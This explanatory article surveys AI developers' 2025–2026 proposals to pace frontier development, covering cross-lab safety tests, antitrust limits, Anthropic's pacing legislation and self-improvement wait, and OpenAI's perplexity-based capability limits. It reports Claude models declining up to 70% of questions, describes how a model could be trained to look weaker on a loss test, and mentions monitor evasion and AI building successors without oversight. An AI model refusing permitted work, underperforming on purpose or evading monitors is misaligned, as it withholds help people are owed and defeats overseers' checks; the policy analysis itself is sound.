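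In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. In one set of tests of how often models invent facts, OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better.

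A rival testing a developer's models has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them. But all the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have delayed a launch. The two companies were also in a commercial dispute. Wired reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said access for safety tests would continue. Since then, both companies have brought in independent evaluators, who can see more than a competitor could.

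OpenAI made the most ambitious promise of cooperation in its 2018 charter. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

In the 2013 model of an AI race, a binding promise of this kind would let the leader take full precautions without fear of being overtaken. OpenAI's promise isn't binding in that sense, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for such a rival, yet the two companies released competing flagship models eight days apart in November 2026.

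### What competition law allows

An agreement between companies to slow development carries much more legal risk than an agreement to share test results. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when rivals agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit or control "technical development, or investment". If five developers agreed not to train a stronger model before June, they could be limiting both.

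Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that harm caused by competition itself was not a defence. European law is more flexible. Companies can justify an agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them and restricts competition no more than necessary. They have to prove all of this, and regulators will be suspicious. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

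A developer can still slow down by itself, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Developers therefore have both a legal and a political reason to take their proposals to governments.

### The proposals of summer 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. The company said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

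The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI backed the statement as a company and offered to work on those tools with other developers and the open-source community, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

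In mid-August there was still no formal agreement to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes two plans that could delay a dangerous model without requiring rivals to negotiate a common schedule. The White House was considering vetting frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry.

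### Amodei's plan and the leaked bill

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September, and Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. He proposed evaluators working inside companies, joint action by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips.

A month later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill did not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state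 laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei's public outline of 30 November is closer to what the critics wanted. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the outline calls for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. However, an outline is easier to make strict than a bill, and how much the rules restrained anyone would depend on how each threshold was defined.

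The plan also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with little human involvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

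Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach an extreme level of capability. A 14-day wait per generation would total 12 weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be shorter in both cases, because the rule does not stop an older model from continuing the research during the wait.

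Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay reports that no incident prompted the decision, unlike OpenAI's pause in the summer. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently did not expect the delay to harm the company much.

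### Altman and Brockman's limits

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They defend competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, but they want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would agree on a limit and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman added that the limits could also rise as human capabilities grow, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

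To apply such a limit, developers need a way to measure a model's intelligence. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had proposed perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Cursor used the same measure to compare base models.

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before reading them, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Its perplexity is *e* to that power, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect predictions would give a perplexity of 1.

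OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss. The next table uses the company's approximate figures for models tested on a fixed internal dataset, taken from a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). The last two columns assume natural logarithms.

| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
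| GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4, effective step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Solving long-open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| New abilities that nobody can yet test for | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

The last row is Pachocki's forecast, in which developers would commit to staying above a certain perplexity until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as better tools for monitoring a model's reasoning. At the rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain calculated for the period since February 2026, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. A limit of 0.70 could therefore matter very soon.

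Pachocki acknowledges that publishing these figures helps OpenAI's competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Publishing them is a notable change from OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published its own loss curve.

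### Objections to a perplexity limit

Jared Kaplan, who published Anthropic's curve, welcomed the idea but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher on capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

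Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to 1% of the tokens in the test. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to 0.83. The model would appear weaker than OpenAI's 0.80 level but would be just as useful for almost everything.

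His remaining concern is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Developers could also spend the waiting time inventing better training methods, as Lorica points out, and make a larger jump when the limit rises.

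Comparing companies' models would be difficult even if no company cheated, because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.9. The second model looks worse per token, but its total loss is lower (180 against 200), so it predicted the passage better. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also need a private set of new text, since a model may have memorised public text.

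Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would use it alongside measures of how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. That seems better, because a developer would find it harder to manipulate all four measures than perplexity alone.

### Verification, defectors and China

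Pachocki had already appealed for coordination in early September. The Rundown AI objected that the appeal left open which companies would take part, what would make them slow down and who would check that they did. Some of the later proposals answer these questions much more fully than others.

| Proposal | Who checks | What happens to a defector | Are Chinese developers covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
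| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet, since it asks for the tools to be built | Nothing yet | Only if governments reach an international agreement |
| Amodei's legislation | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block training or deployment | At most those operating in the United States |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its embedded evaluators could | It loses credibility | No |
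| Altman and Brockman's limits, measured by perplexity | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Amodei's legislation is the only one of these proposals with a real penalty. Under a voluntary agreement, a company that broke its promise might gain months on its rivals, who would then have to decide whether to keep theirs. Under OpenAI's safety framework, one defection could also give OpenAI grounds to relax its own safeguards, which would weaken the whole agreement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

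Competition also makes verification harder. METR spent time inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removals, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could see all the evidence, but the public would still have to trust the inspector.

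Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a partial solution. The company reports the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures. If several developers published the same measures, outsiders could see whether a promised slowdown was happening, without learning how any developer trains its models.

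Chinese developers are not part of any of these arrangements so far. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its access to advanced chips limited, and supports three export-control bills for that purpose. Chinese officials may reasonably ask why they should slow down for a country that is also trying to hold them back. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful after an accident but does not limit what anyone trains.

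Perplexity could be easiest to check for models from the Chinese developers that publish their parameters, because anyone can download these models and run them on a private set of text. Further training can distort the result, so evaluators would also want the base model. But they could run the test only after release, which is too late to enforce a limit.
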